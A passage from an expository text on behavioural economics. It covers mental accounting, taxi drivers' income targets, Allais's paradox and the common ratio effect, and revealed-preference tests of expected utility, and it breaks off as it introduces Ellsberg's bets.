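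Her purchases fit this model if, for some grouping, we can find a utility U for each period and a positive value λ for an extra pound in each account in each period, such that for any two periods s and t:

U(s) ≤ U(t) + the sum over accounts of λ(t) × (cost at period t's prices of what she bought in s − what she spent in t)

With a single account, this condition is equivalent to GARP. The shopper who spent £10 on 4 apples and 8 loaves in week 1 and £10 on 10 apples in week 2 shows why. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost less, so both differences are negative. Each basket would then need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

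Now suppose she has one account for apples and another for bread. Suppose also that an extra pound in the apple account is worth 2 in week 1 and 1 in week 2, while an extra pound in the bread account is worth 1 in week 1 and 2 in week 2. The two baskets can then have utilities of 12 and 10. In week 1, for example, the second basket would have cost £3 more in apples and £8 less in bread, which gives 12 + 2 × 3 − 1 × 8 = 10, as the condition requires. Her choices no longer contradict each other, because she could not spend bread money on apples.

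The same method works for any purchases if every good has its own account. We can then choose the values so that every good has an effective price of 1 in every period, and a shopper who faces constant prices cannot contradict herself. The theory therefore rules out no purchases, much like Kalai and colleagues' theory with a ranking for nearly every option. Purchases can contradict the theory only if some goods must share an account.

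Accounts are often separate in a stronger sense. Blow and Crawford call them separable if how a person trades apples for bread does not depend on her clothes. Her purchases then need to satisfy GARP only within each account. The shopper fails this test if apples and bread share a food account but passes if each has its own, so the result depends on a grouping that we cannot see. Ten goods can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twelve in over four million, and some of these groupings may fit by luck. Blow and Crawford suggest starting from groupings that make economic sense and preferring those that rule out the most behaviour.

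Passing the test for separable accounts does not make a person rational overall, because it takes the split between accounts as given. In true two-stage budgeting, she must also be able to justify the split. One version of the test treats each account as a single good, with its own quantity and price, and applies GARP to these. A family might manage its food and clothing budgets sensibly and still divide its money like this:

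| | Price of food | Price of clothes | Food bought | Clothes bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £1 | £2 | 20 units | 40 units | £100 |
| February | £2 | £1 | 40 units | 20 units | £100 |

In both months, the family could have bought the other month's basket for £80. Each month it spent most of its money on whichever was more expensive, and no single preference between food and clothes can justify both splits. Testing GARP within each account would not reveal this.

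The effect of a label is easier to test, because we can observe the labelled sum. The UK government gives older people a Winter Fuel Payment in cash, which they can spend on anything. A pensioner who gets £200 and spends £300 on fuel would have spent at least £200 on it anyway, so the label has no effect on her. If she spends exactly £200, she may be treating the money as reserved for fuel. Blow and Crawford derive the conditions for each of these models but do not apply them to data.

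### Taxi drivers

The longest dispute about separate budgets concerns effort. Taxi drivers who rent their cabs by the shift can choose when to stop, and some economists think they keep a separate account for each day and go home when they reach a target income. A driver who did this would earn less than one who worked the same total hours but split them evenly between busy and quiet days. Suppose a driver can earn £40 an hour on a busy day and £20 on a quiet one. With a target of £200 a day, the driver would work 5 hours on the busy day and 10 on the quiet one, earning £400 in total. Working 7.5 hours on each day would bring in £450.

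| Rule | Hours on busy day | Hours on quiet day | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at £200 | 5 | 10 | £400 |
| Work the same hours each day | 7.5 | 7.5 | £450 |
| Work longer when it pays more | 10 | 5 | £500 |

In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. A daily earnings target could be a form of self-control, because a driver who lets herself stop early on bad days may do so too often. But fixed hours would also prevent this, and in the example they bring in £50 more.

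The economist Henry Farber disputed the finding. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by the hours worked, so overstating a driver's hours also understates her hourly earnings. Such errors make drivers seem to work longer when pay is low, even if they don't. In a 2005 study, Farber analysed drivers' decisions trip by trip and found that the chance of stopping depended mainly on how long they had been working, while how much they had earned had no clear effect. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's data and argued that drivers have targets for both hours and income, based on what they expect from a normal day.

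In 2015 Farber analysed a far larger data set, records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, as standard theory predicts, and income targets seemed to play only a small part. This is strong evidence against the idea that most drivers stop work once they have earned a fixed sum.

Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found in 2021 that drivers are more likely to stop after earning an unusually large amount, but that recent earnings matter much more than earnings from early in the shift. If drivers had a fixed daily target, an extra £20 should have the same effect whenever they earned it. Thakral and Tô suggest that drivers have a target that adjusts during the shift as they get used to what they have already earned. Researchers can test this only if they specify how quickly the target adjusts, because a target that could move freely would fit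 any stopping time.

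## Allais's paradox: another goal or a mistake?

The best-known challenge to expected utility theory consists of two simple choices between gambles, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Many people choose in a way that breaks the independence axiom. They may be making a mistake, or they may have a goal besides money, such as avoiding regret. If they have such a goal, they fit Soklakov's description of people who look irrational only because we have overlooked one of their goals.

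### Two pairs of gambles

Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, gives the choices in their original form, with prizes in French francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

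Allais thought that a very prudent person would take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of 500 million in the second. The problem is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles each gamble. The table shows what each ticket pays, in millions.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
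| First choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so only the first 11 tickets can make a difference. On those tickets, the safer option pays the same in both choices, and so does the riskier option. Independence therefore requires her to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

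The algebra gives the same result. If she prefers the certain 100 million, then u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0). Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves:

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

Her second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function for money fits both choices. Concluding that she violates independence in particular also requires assuming that only the final probabilities matter to her, not how they come about.

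Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a simpler pair of choices in 1979. The first was between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The second was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. In the first choice, 80 per cent of people took the certain 3,000, but in the second, 65 per cent took the chance of 4,000. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the majority's first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), which the majority's second choice contradicts. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because the ratio between the two chances of winning is the same in both choices.

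Mongin argues that Allais meant his example to address how a rational person should choose, although most economists now treat the choices in it as evidence about how people behave. At a conference in Paris in 1952, where he and a group of American economists mainly debated rational choice in this sense, Allais offered the example as a case in which sensible people would reject independence. On this view, whether people have good reasons to choose as Allais expected matters more than how many do so.

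### How often the pattern appears

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed 83 experiments with 9,152 observations and concluded that the paradox is fragile. They later compared it with the common ratio effect in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* People show the reverse pattern when they take the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second.

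| | Usual pattern | No clear pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's choices (81 designs) | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio (143 designs) | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Allais's pattern is more likely when the prizes are large and imaginary, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. In a 2012 study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, only 6 of 74 students broke independence in either direction when they chose between small real prizes. About half the participants from the general Dutch population did so when the prizes were imaginary millions.

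The pattern also depends on the exact odds. Allais's riskier option replaces 11 chances in 100 of the middle prize with 10 chances of the top prize and one of nothing. Experiments that divide these chances evenly between the top prize and nothing tend to find the reverse pattern. In one of them, 44 per cent of participants showed it and 4 per cent showed the usual pattern.

The way researchers describe the gambles also has a large effect on what people choose. In 1989, John Conlisk gave one group Allais's choices in the ordinary form and another group a three-step version with the same final chances. In the first group, 44 per cent showed Allais's pattern and 7 per cent the reverse. In the second, the figures were 11 and 17 per cent. A wish for security could explain why people are more careful when millions are at stake, but it does not easily explain Conlisk's result, because the chance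 of ending up with each prize was the same in both versions.

Experience with risk may reduce the pattern. John List and Michael Haigh compared students with professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. According to *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, participants made two choices. The first was between $7 for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of $7, a 20 per cent chance of $10 and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between a 25 per cent chance of $7 and a 20 per cent chance of $10.

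| | Number | Consistent with expected utility | Allais's pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Traders | 54 | 70.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |

Nearly a third of the traders still broke independence, but they did so about equally in both directions, as we would expect from random mistakes. The groups were small, and people who become traders may differ from students in ways other than experience.

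### Separating preferences from noise

Random slips can also produce the usual pattern in someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose a woman's utility is 9 for 3,000 and 10 for 4,000. An 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 8 to her, so she prefers the certain 3,000 by 1 unit. In the second choice, a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth 2.25 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 2, so she prefers the chance of 3,000 by only 0.25. Suppose also that moods and lapses of attention add a separate random amount to each difference, equally likely to be anywhere between −1.25 and 1.25. She will then take her preferred option 90 per cent of the time in the first choice and 60 per cent in the second. She will show the usual pattern, taking the certain 3,000 and then the chance of 4,000, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent of the time, and the reverse only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 per cent of the time.

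McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people for amounts of money instead of choices. With Kahneman and Tversky's gambles, for example, we could ask what certain sum is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and then what prize, at a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Someone who maximises expected utility should give the same answer to both questions. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic difference between the two answers of the kind the common ratio effect implies.

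Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, dispute this conclusion. They show that noise can bias the average valuations too, unless people are exactly neutral about risk. They prefer a test based on which option most people take in each choice. In the example above, slips reduce the woman's preference for the safer option from 90 to 60 per cent, but never below half. If most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, this kind of noise cannot explain the switch. By this test, 41 per cent of the 143 common ratio designs show the usual effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10 per cent.

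A sceptic could still attribute the majority's switch to mistakes. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both choices and the rest prefer the riskier one. If nobody makes a mistake in the first choice, two thirds will take the safer option, but only one third will take it in the second if those who prefer safety find that choice so hard that they pick at random. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a theory that allows for this much error is almost impossible to reject. They simulated 10,000 samples of choices by people who follow prospect theory, and this lenient standard rejected expected utility in only 3 of them, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

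The effect also depends on which gambles researchers choose. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how a person who follows prospect theory would choose across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Her preference reversed in only 383 (10.5 per cent), because in most of the others one option was clearly better. The older experiments concentrated on gambles that make a reversal likely, which may be why McGranaghan and colleagues, who used a wider range, found fewer reversals.

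Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, give stronger evidence that some reversals are real. In Zurich, 115 students made each choice 11 times while a computer recorded how long they took. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the times help separate real preferences from noise. The method leaves ambiguous cases unclassified, but it identified a preference in almost 90 per cent of cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9 and 14 per cent of people preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and between 52 and 65 per cent did when the chances of winning were lower. Allais's own pattern was weaker and appeared in only two of three problems. The common ratio effect therefore seems to reflect real preferences for some people and some gambles, though noise probably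 exaggerates it in many experiments.

These results also limit how several goals could explain the effect. Suppose each of a person's goals has its own utility function, and one goal, picked at random, governs each choice. Each function ranks the two gambles in the second choice in the same order as the two options in the first. Over many choices, she would therefore take the certain 3,000 as often as the 25 per cent chance of 3,000, so random switching between goals cannot produce the common ratio effect. Several goals can produce it only if the options offered influence which goal governs the choice, or if several goals jointly govern a choice.

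### Regret and security

Avoiding regret is a goal that depends on which options were available. Someone who turns down 100 million francs and ends up with nothing may feel much worse than someone who never had the chance to be rich. Regret can even lead people to choose a gamble that another one stochastically dominates. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same random number determines the outcome of both gambles.

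| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but Gamble 1 gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38 per cent, so Gamble 1 is better under any utility function that rises with money. But if the last column comes up, a person who took Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered 90 people this choice in 1992, with prizes a third as large, in pounds, 42 per cent took Gamble 2. In other experiments, such effects mostly disappeared when researchers described the gambles in words instead of columns, so people may anticipate regret only when the comparison is in front of them.

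This theory of regret predicts that Allais's pattern depends on how people imagine the draw. If the same ticket settles both options, as in the table of 100 tickets, a person who takes the risk and draws ticket 1 feels the same regret in both choices, because she gets nothing and would have had 100 million with the other option. Regret then gives her no reason to switch. It does so only if she imagines a separate draw for each option. She then knows that taking the risk in the first choice may lose her a certain 100 million, while in the second choice the option she turned down would probably have paid nothing anyway. Researchers can therefore test whether regret causes the pattern by showing people how the outcomes of the two options line up.

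A person may instead want security, and care more about eliminating a small chance of ending up with nothing than about slightly reducing a large one. In Allais's first choice, taking the safer option reduces the chance of nothing from 1 per cent to zero. In the second, it reduces the chance from 90 to 89 per cent. Under expected utility theory, both reductions must have the same value, however much a person dreads getting nothing.

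In 2021, Elif Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues tested whether people want certainty itself or only want to avoid getting nothing. They added a choice in which the other 89 tickets pay more than any other prize. Neither option has a certain outcome, but only the safer one rules out getting nothing. People who had shown Allais's pattern should take the riskier option if they were attracted only to certainty, and the safer one if they wanted to avoid getting nothing. The results gave significant evidence that people want to avoid getting nothing, but not that they prefer certainty itself.

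### A cautious person with two utility functions

Several goals acting together can also produce the common ratio effect. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe a person who is unsure how to evaluate gambles and has a set of utility functions in mind. For each function, she works out the gamble's certainty equivalent, the certain sum that is exactly as good as the gamble. She then values the gamble at the lowest of these sums.

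Suppose she has two utility functions, v₁ and v₂. Under v₁, each of the first 500 units of money adds 1 unit of utility, and each further unit adds 0.5. Under v₂, each of the first 3,000 units adds 1, and each further unit adds 0.1.

| | Utility of 3,000 | Utility of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 500 + 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,750 | 500 + 0.5 × 3,500 = 2,250 |
| v₂ | 3,000 | 3,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 3,100 |

Under v₁, the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2,250 = 1,800. A certain 3,100 gives the same utility, since 500 + 0.5 × 2,600 = 1,800. Under v₂, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3,100 = 2,480, which equals the utility of a certain 2,480. The same method gives the other values in this table.

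| | Certainty equivalent under v₁ | Certainty equivalent under v₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,100 | 2,480 | 2,480 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 437.5 | 750 | 437.5 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 450 | 620 | 450 |

She takes a certain 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Using v₁ alone, she would take the chance of 4,000 both times, and using v₂ alone, she would take the 3,000 both times. She reverses because her caution makes v₂ decisive in the first choice and v₁ in the second. A certain sum has an advantage because both functions give it the same value, so caution never lowers that value.

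This model may be the clearest example of what Soklakov has in mind, since each part of the person maximises expected utility but the person as a whole does not. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that it can also describe someone with incomplete preferences who chooses cautiously when she is unsure how options compare. But the functions could equally represent one person's uncertainty about how much she will enjoy the money, since the mathematics doesn't require them to represent different goals.

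The model does not allow her to choose an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 over a certain 3,000 and also strictly prefer a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. This reverse pattern therefore counts against the model, and it appeared clearly in about a tenth of the common ratio designs and a fifth of the Allais designs. The model excludes it because, if she makes the first choice, that gamble's lowest certainty equivalent must be at least 3,000, so no function in her set ranks it below the certain sum. Each function satisfies independence, so none ranks the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 below the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 either.

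Other alternatives to expected utility have similar problems. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested both of Allais's effects over a wide range of prizes and probabilities and found regularities that no prominent model explains. They propose a new model based on a gamble's "upside potential", but because it was designed to fit these regularities, it still needs to be tested on new choices.

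### Adding regret to the outcome

We can make Allais's pattern fit expected utility theory by describing the outcomes differently. *Counterfactual Desirability* discusses a common defence of the pattern, that getting nothing is worse when one could have had money for certain. Suppose someone's utility is 90 for 100 million francs, 100 for 500 million, and ordinarily 0 for nothing. In the second choice, the 11 per cent chance of 100 million is worth 9.9 and the 10 per cent chance of 500 million is worth 10, so she takes the chance of 500 million. In the first choice, the riskier option is worth 90.1 and the certain 100 million is worth 90. But if getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune has a utility of −20, the riskier option is worth only 89.9 and she takes the certain money.

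Under the new description, she maximises expected utility. Whether that description passes Broome's test depends on whether it is rational to care about regret. Many people would think it reasonable to want to avoid bitter regret. Others would say she should ignore a feeling that doesn't change how much money she has.

The new description also makes the theory harder to apply. Completeness now requires her to rank gambles that lead to "nothing, after turning down a certain 100 million" even when nobody has offered her a certain 100 million. Such gambles cannot exist, so we cannot observe her choosing between them. As with the dictators who could take money, utilities measured from choices on one menu may not predict choices from another. In Soklakov's equations, the value of an investment would then depend on the other investments the buyer had turned down.

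To keep the theory from fitting every choice, we would have to measure regret separately or limit where it can occur. For example, we could predict that people will show Allais's pattern less often if they will never learn what the other option would have paid. Finding the pattern just as common in that case would count against the regret explanation. With such restrictions, adding regret gives us a more specific theory of what people want.

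### Asking people whether they meant it

Another way to distinguish a goal from an error is to show people that they have broken a rule and let them reconsider. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility theory, reversed his own preference on reflection and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether others would do the same after reading arguments about Allais's choices. Their participants mostly kept their original choices, but the sample was only 29 people and the prizes were imaginary. More recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, with real incentives, also found that people often kept choices that broke the rule after reading arguments against those choices.

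In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow. Each rule was shown as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for gambles. Participants could let the rule determine a choice or choose for themselves. Next they chose between gambles that often lead people to break the rules. If they broke a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and their choices side by side, and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine how much real money they received.

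The experiment also included the opposite of each rule, in case people agreed to whatever the researchers proposed. The next table shows what participants did each time they broke a rule they had endorsed. The rows do not add up to 100 per cent because some people changed their choices and still broke the rule, or changed both.

| Rule | People who endorsed it | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
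|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 14% | 24% | 28% | 38% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The evidence is good for transitivity but much weaker for independence. People left nearly half of their independence violations unchanged, and their revisions did not differ significantly from those they made for the opposite of independence, a rule that hardly anyone could have a good reason to follow. In an online version with 500 people, the two sets of revisions were almost identical, and people changed their choices in 31 per cent of cases under both rules.

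In 2026, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people (*Reconsidering mistakes*). They found that people regard violations of transitivity and of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes, but found no such evidence for violations of independence or stochastic dominance.

People do not necessarily break independence on purpose. Participants left 49 per cent of their violations of stochastic dominance unchanged, even though 90 per cent of participants had endorsed the rule. Few can have wanted a worse chance of winning money. They may not have understood why their choices broke the rule, or may have been tired of revising. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, participants left a third of violations unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and nearly two thirds at their last.

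Some evidence suggests that people would follow independence if they recognised it. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found in 2021 that people who gave different answers to a problem presented as a simple gamble and as a gamble in stages tended to revise them in line with independence once they saw both versions together. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, the people who did best on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop the axiom as to change their choices, while those who did worse were more likely to change their choices. If breaking independence were simply a reasoning error, we would expect the better reasoners to correct it more often.

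Herweg and colleagues repeated the method with several changes. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the ordinary rules look more attractive. They set out the gambles in columns so that people could see what they might regret. They also tested branch independence instead of independence itself. Under branch independence, if two gambles share a payoff, replacing it with the same new payoff in both should not change which gamble a person prefers. We used this rule to compare Allais's choices ticket by ticket.

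The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person later changed her choices and endorsed the rule, and intentional if she kept her choices and finally rejected the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations with a clear pattern were intentional. The researchers could classify about half the participants, and 52 per cent of these broke at least one rule intentionally. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except stochastic dominance. The researchers picked the gambles to provoke regret, so these figures show that some people defend their violations but not how often people do so in everyday choices.

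### The same pattern without risk

If people break the axioms because of regret or a wish for security, the pattern should disappear when there is no risk. Prospect theory instead explains the pattern by assuming that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Suppose someone treats an 80 per cent chance as if it were 68 per cent, a 25 per cent chance as 29 per cent and a 20 per cent chance as 26 per cent, and values money in proportion to its amount. The 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is then worth 2,720 to her, less than the certain 3,000. The 20 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040, more than the 870 she assigns to the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. This reproduces the common ratio effect but does not explain why she distorts the probabilities.

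Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the distortion depends on risk. Participants valued ordinary gambles, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10 per cent of $25. This mirror is worth exactly $2.50, so regret and security cannot affect its value. Yet people valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles, and those who showed the distortion strongly in one task tended to show it in the other. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that economists attribute to risk attitudes comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options.

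Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused many participants. Three quarters made at least one error on questions that tested their understanding of the instructions. These participants also chose stochastically dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The pattern for the riskless tasks seemed to disappear among the quarter who made no errors. On this account, many participants valued the mirrors like gambles because they had not understood the difference.

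Oprea (2025) argued in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern disappears only for the median participant in this smaller group. It remains in the average, which is possible if most people value a mirror correctly and a minority make large errors in the same direction. In a shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea added that the original paper does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, so the dispute is about what the theory describes.

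The experiment shows that some people produce the typical pattern without any goal related to risk, though how many do so is still in doubt. The cause may also be different when the risk is real. A person might misjudge 10 per cent of $25 because of poor arithmetic but undervalue a gamble because she fears regret. Researchers could test the link between complexity and Allais's paradox more directly by offering riskless versions of his choices, or of Kahneman and Tversky's. Someone who takes 3,000 instead of a certain payment of 80 per cent of 4,000 gives up 200 for no reason.

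### Thinking as a cost

Even a mistake may be sensible if avoiding it would take too much effort. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths evaluate the method a person uses to decide, rather than each decision on its own, and call this resource-rational analysis. For them, the best method has the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and mental effort it takes.

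Suppose a careful comparison always finds the better of two options, but takes effort that a person would pay £1 to avoid. A quick rule, such as taking a guaranteed sum whenever one is offered, takes no effort but picks the worse option one time in five, losing her £2 on average each time it does. The rule therefore costs her an average of 40p per decision, so she is better off using it. If all the prizes were ten times larger, the rule would cost her £4 per decision, and she would be better off making the careful comparison.

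Saving effort is then one more goal, and a person who breaks independence can still be maximising expected utility over methods of deciding. This fits Soklakov's defence of mental shortcuts, but it does not help the theory predict which gamble she will take.

There is some evidence that people show Allais's pattern because they are saving effort. In the experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed, the pattern was about half as common with real money as with imaginary money, which gives people no financial reason to think hard. It was also less common when researchers described the gambles in steps, which may make them easier to compare. But larger real prizes made the pattern more likely. If people broke independence only to save effort, they should have taken more care as the prizes grew.

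A supporter could reply that large prizes also make people more anxious, or that the sums were still too small to justify the effort. The theory becomes impossible to refute if we can decide how burdensome thinking is after seeing the results, just as it does if we can add goals at will. Researchers would need to measure this burden beforehand, perhaps from how much people will pay to avoid similar calculations, and specify which methods people can use. The theory would then fail if people kept using a quick rule when its expected losses clearly outweighed the burden of a better method.

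The effort-saving explanation would also fail if people kept their choices when the better method took almost no effort. The revision experiments come close to testing this, because the researchers do most of the comparison for the participants, though following the explanation still takes some effort. If someone understands the table of 100 tickets, is choosing for a large real prize and still keeps Allais's pattern, she is not saving effort, and another goal is the more likely explanation.

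## How closely real choices fit the theory, and how well it predicts

Allais's choices test one axiom, using gambles that economists designed so that people would violate it. We cannot infer from them how well people's decisions fit expected utility theory as a whole, which of its axioms fails most often, or how well the theory predicts new choices. Predictive accuracy matters most to anyone who wants to use the theory.

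### Fifty investments

Dembo and colleagues used three securities and three equally likely events so that their experiment could test all the axioms together. Each of 168 students at two Californian universities divided 50 budgets among the securities, at prices that a computer drew at random. The computer then picked one of the 50 decisions, and the student received the payoff from that decision.

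Some students followed recognisable rules. One put nearly everything into the cheapest security, as someone who cares only about the average payoff would. Another removed the risk by buying almost equal numbers of all three. Yet another spent about a third of the budget on each, as Soklakov's investor with an R of 1 would at these odds. These three students came close to maximising expected utility, but most students' choices were harder to describe.

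| Standard | Share with a perfect score | Share scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Fits one that respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Fits expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Because the three events are equally likely, a student who respects dominance never buys fewer units of a cheaper security than of a more expensive one. Suppose the securities cost £1, £2 and £3, each unit pays £1 if its event happens, and she spends £100 on 10, 30 and 10 units. She has a one-in-three chance of getting £30 and a two-in-three chance of getting £10. She could have had the same chances for £80 by buying 30, 10 and 10 units. This choice does not violate GARP, since she might prefer to have money when the second event happens. If we also require dominance, her score can be at most 0.8.

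At the 0.95 cut-off, 72 per cent of students failed the dominance standard, and only another 12 per cent passed it but failed expected utility, which adds independence. The average score for dominance was 0.875, or 0.125 short of perfect. Adding independence lowered the average by only another 0.023, to 0.852. For 39 per cent of students, it did not lower the score.

Most alternatives to expected utility, including the modern version of prospect theory, drop the independence axiom but still assume that people rank options consistently and respect dominance. None of these theories can score higher than the dominance standard, so for most students they could score only slightly higher than expected utility.

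This is not because expected utility is an easy test to pass. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who never violated dominance but otherwise chose at random, and just over 20 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility. In a version with only two securities, more than 80 per cent did.

But the results don't show that people respect independence. If one bad mistake has reduced a student's score to 0.8, a breach of independence that wastes 5 per cent of her budget may not lower it further. Dembo and colleagues partly dealt with this by scoring random halves of each student's choices, since many of those halves would leave out any single mistake. The pattern remained. The experiment also didn't include the very small probabilities in Allais's choices, where people seem most likely to break independence.

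Experiments with two securities give similar results, though they support rival theories slightly more. *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2017) reanalysed three of them. About half the people who passed GARP at a reasonable cut-off also fitted expected utility. Some of the others seemed to fit rank-dependent utility, in which the weight a person gives an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes, as in modern prospect theory. One of the Californian students also behaved this way, often buying equal numbers of two securities even though their prices differed.

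### Contradictions between two choices

Two choices are enough to break GARP, like those of the shopper who bought the mixed basket one week and the ten apples the next. A longer chain can break it without reversing any direct comparison, as when someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

Some theories, including the regret theories that several economists proposed in 1982, allow people to have stable preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who fits such a theory makes the same choice whenever she compares the same two options, so she may produce inconsistent chains of three or more options but never contradicts herself within a pair. Experiments with three securities can test this prediction, but experiments with two cannot, because every inconsistent chain in them contains a contradictory pair.

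Dembo and colleagues found that every student who failed GARP had made at least one pair of choices that contradicted each other. The median student had made four such pairs. For all but four students, the smallest budget cut that removed the contradictory pairs also removed every other inconsistency. Stable circular preferences, whether they come from regret or from a fixed set of selves that vote, therefore cannot explain the choices.

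Some of these inconsistencies could arise because a person's different selves take turns choosing. Bob's Jekyll and Hyde selves alternate, so one might buy a basket that the other had rejected, and those two choices would contradict each other. Dembo and colleagues mention a related possibility, that a person chooses optimally from each budget but has preferences that shift with a budget-dependent reference point. They also suggest that people may use rules of thumb or consider only some of the available portfolios.

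But if each self respects dominance, every single choice will too, so alternating selves could not produce the £20 mistake. The published scores combine mistakes within one choice with contradictions between choices, so they do not show how much of the shortfall a change of goals could explain. A separate count of the mistakes within single choices would help, because if they account for most of the shortfall, multiple rationality explains little of it.

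Carelessness would also create contradictory pairs. But if it came in occasional lapses, a student's score should vary a lot depending on which choices we include. Scores for random halves of the data had a correlation of 0.97 with scores for all 50 decisions, which suggests that mistakes or shifts of preference run through the whole session. To distinguish mistakes from shifts of preference, researchers could offer the same budgets several times, under conditions they expect to bring out different goals.

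### When the odds are unknown

The students in this experiment knew the odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to people who don't know the odds. He showed that someone who satisfies his axioms acts as if she had her own probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with a set of bets. In the best-known version, a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person makes two choices between bets with the same prize.

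| | Option 1 wins on | Option 2 wins on |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Black |
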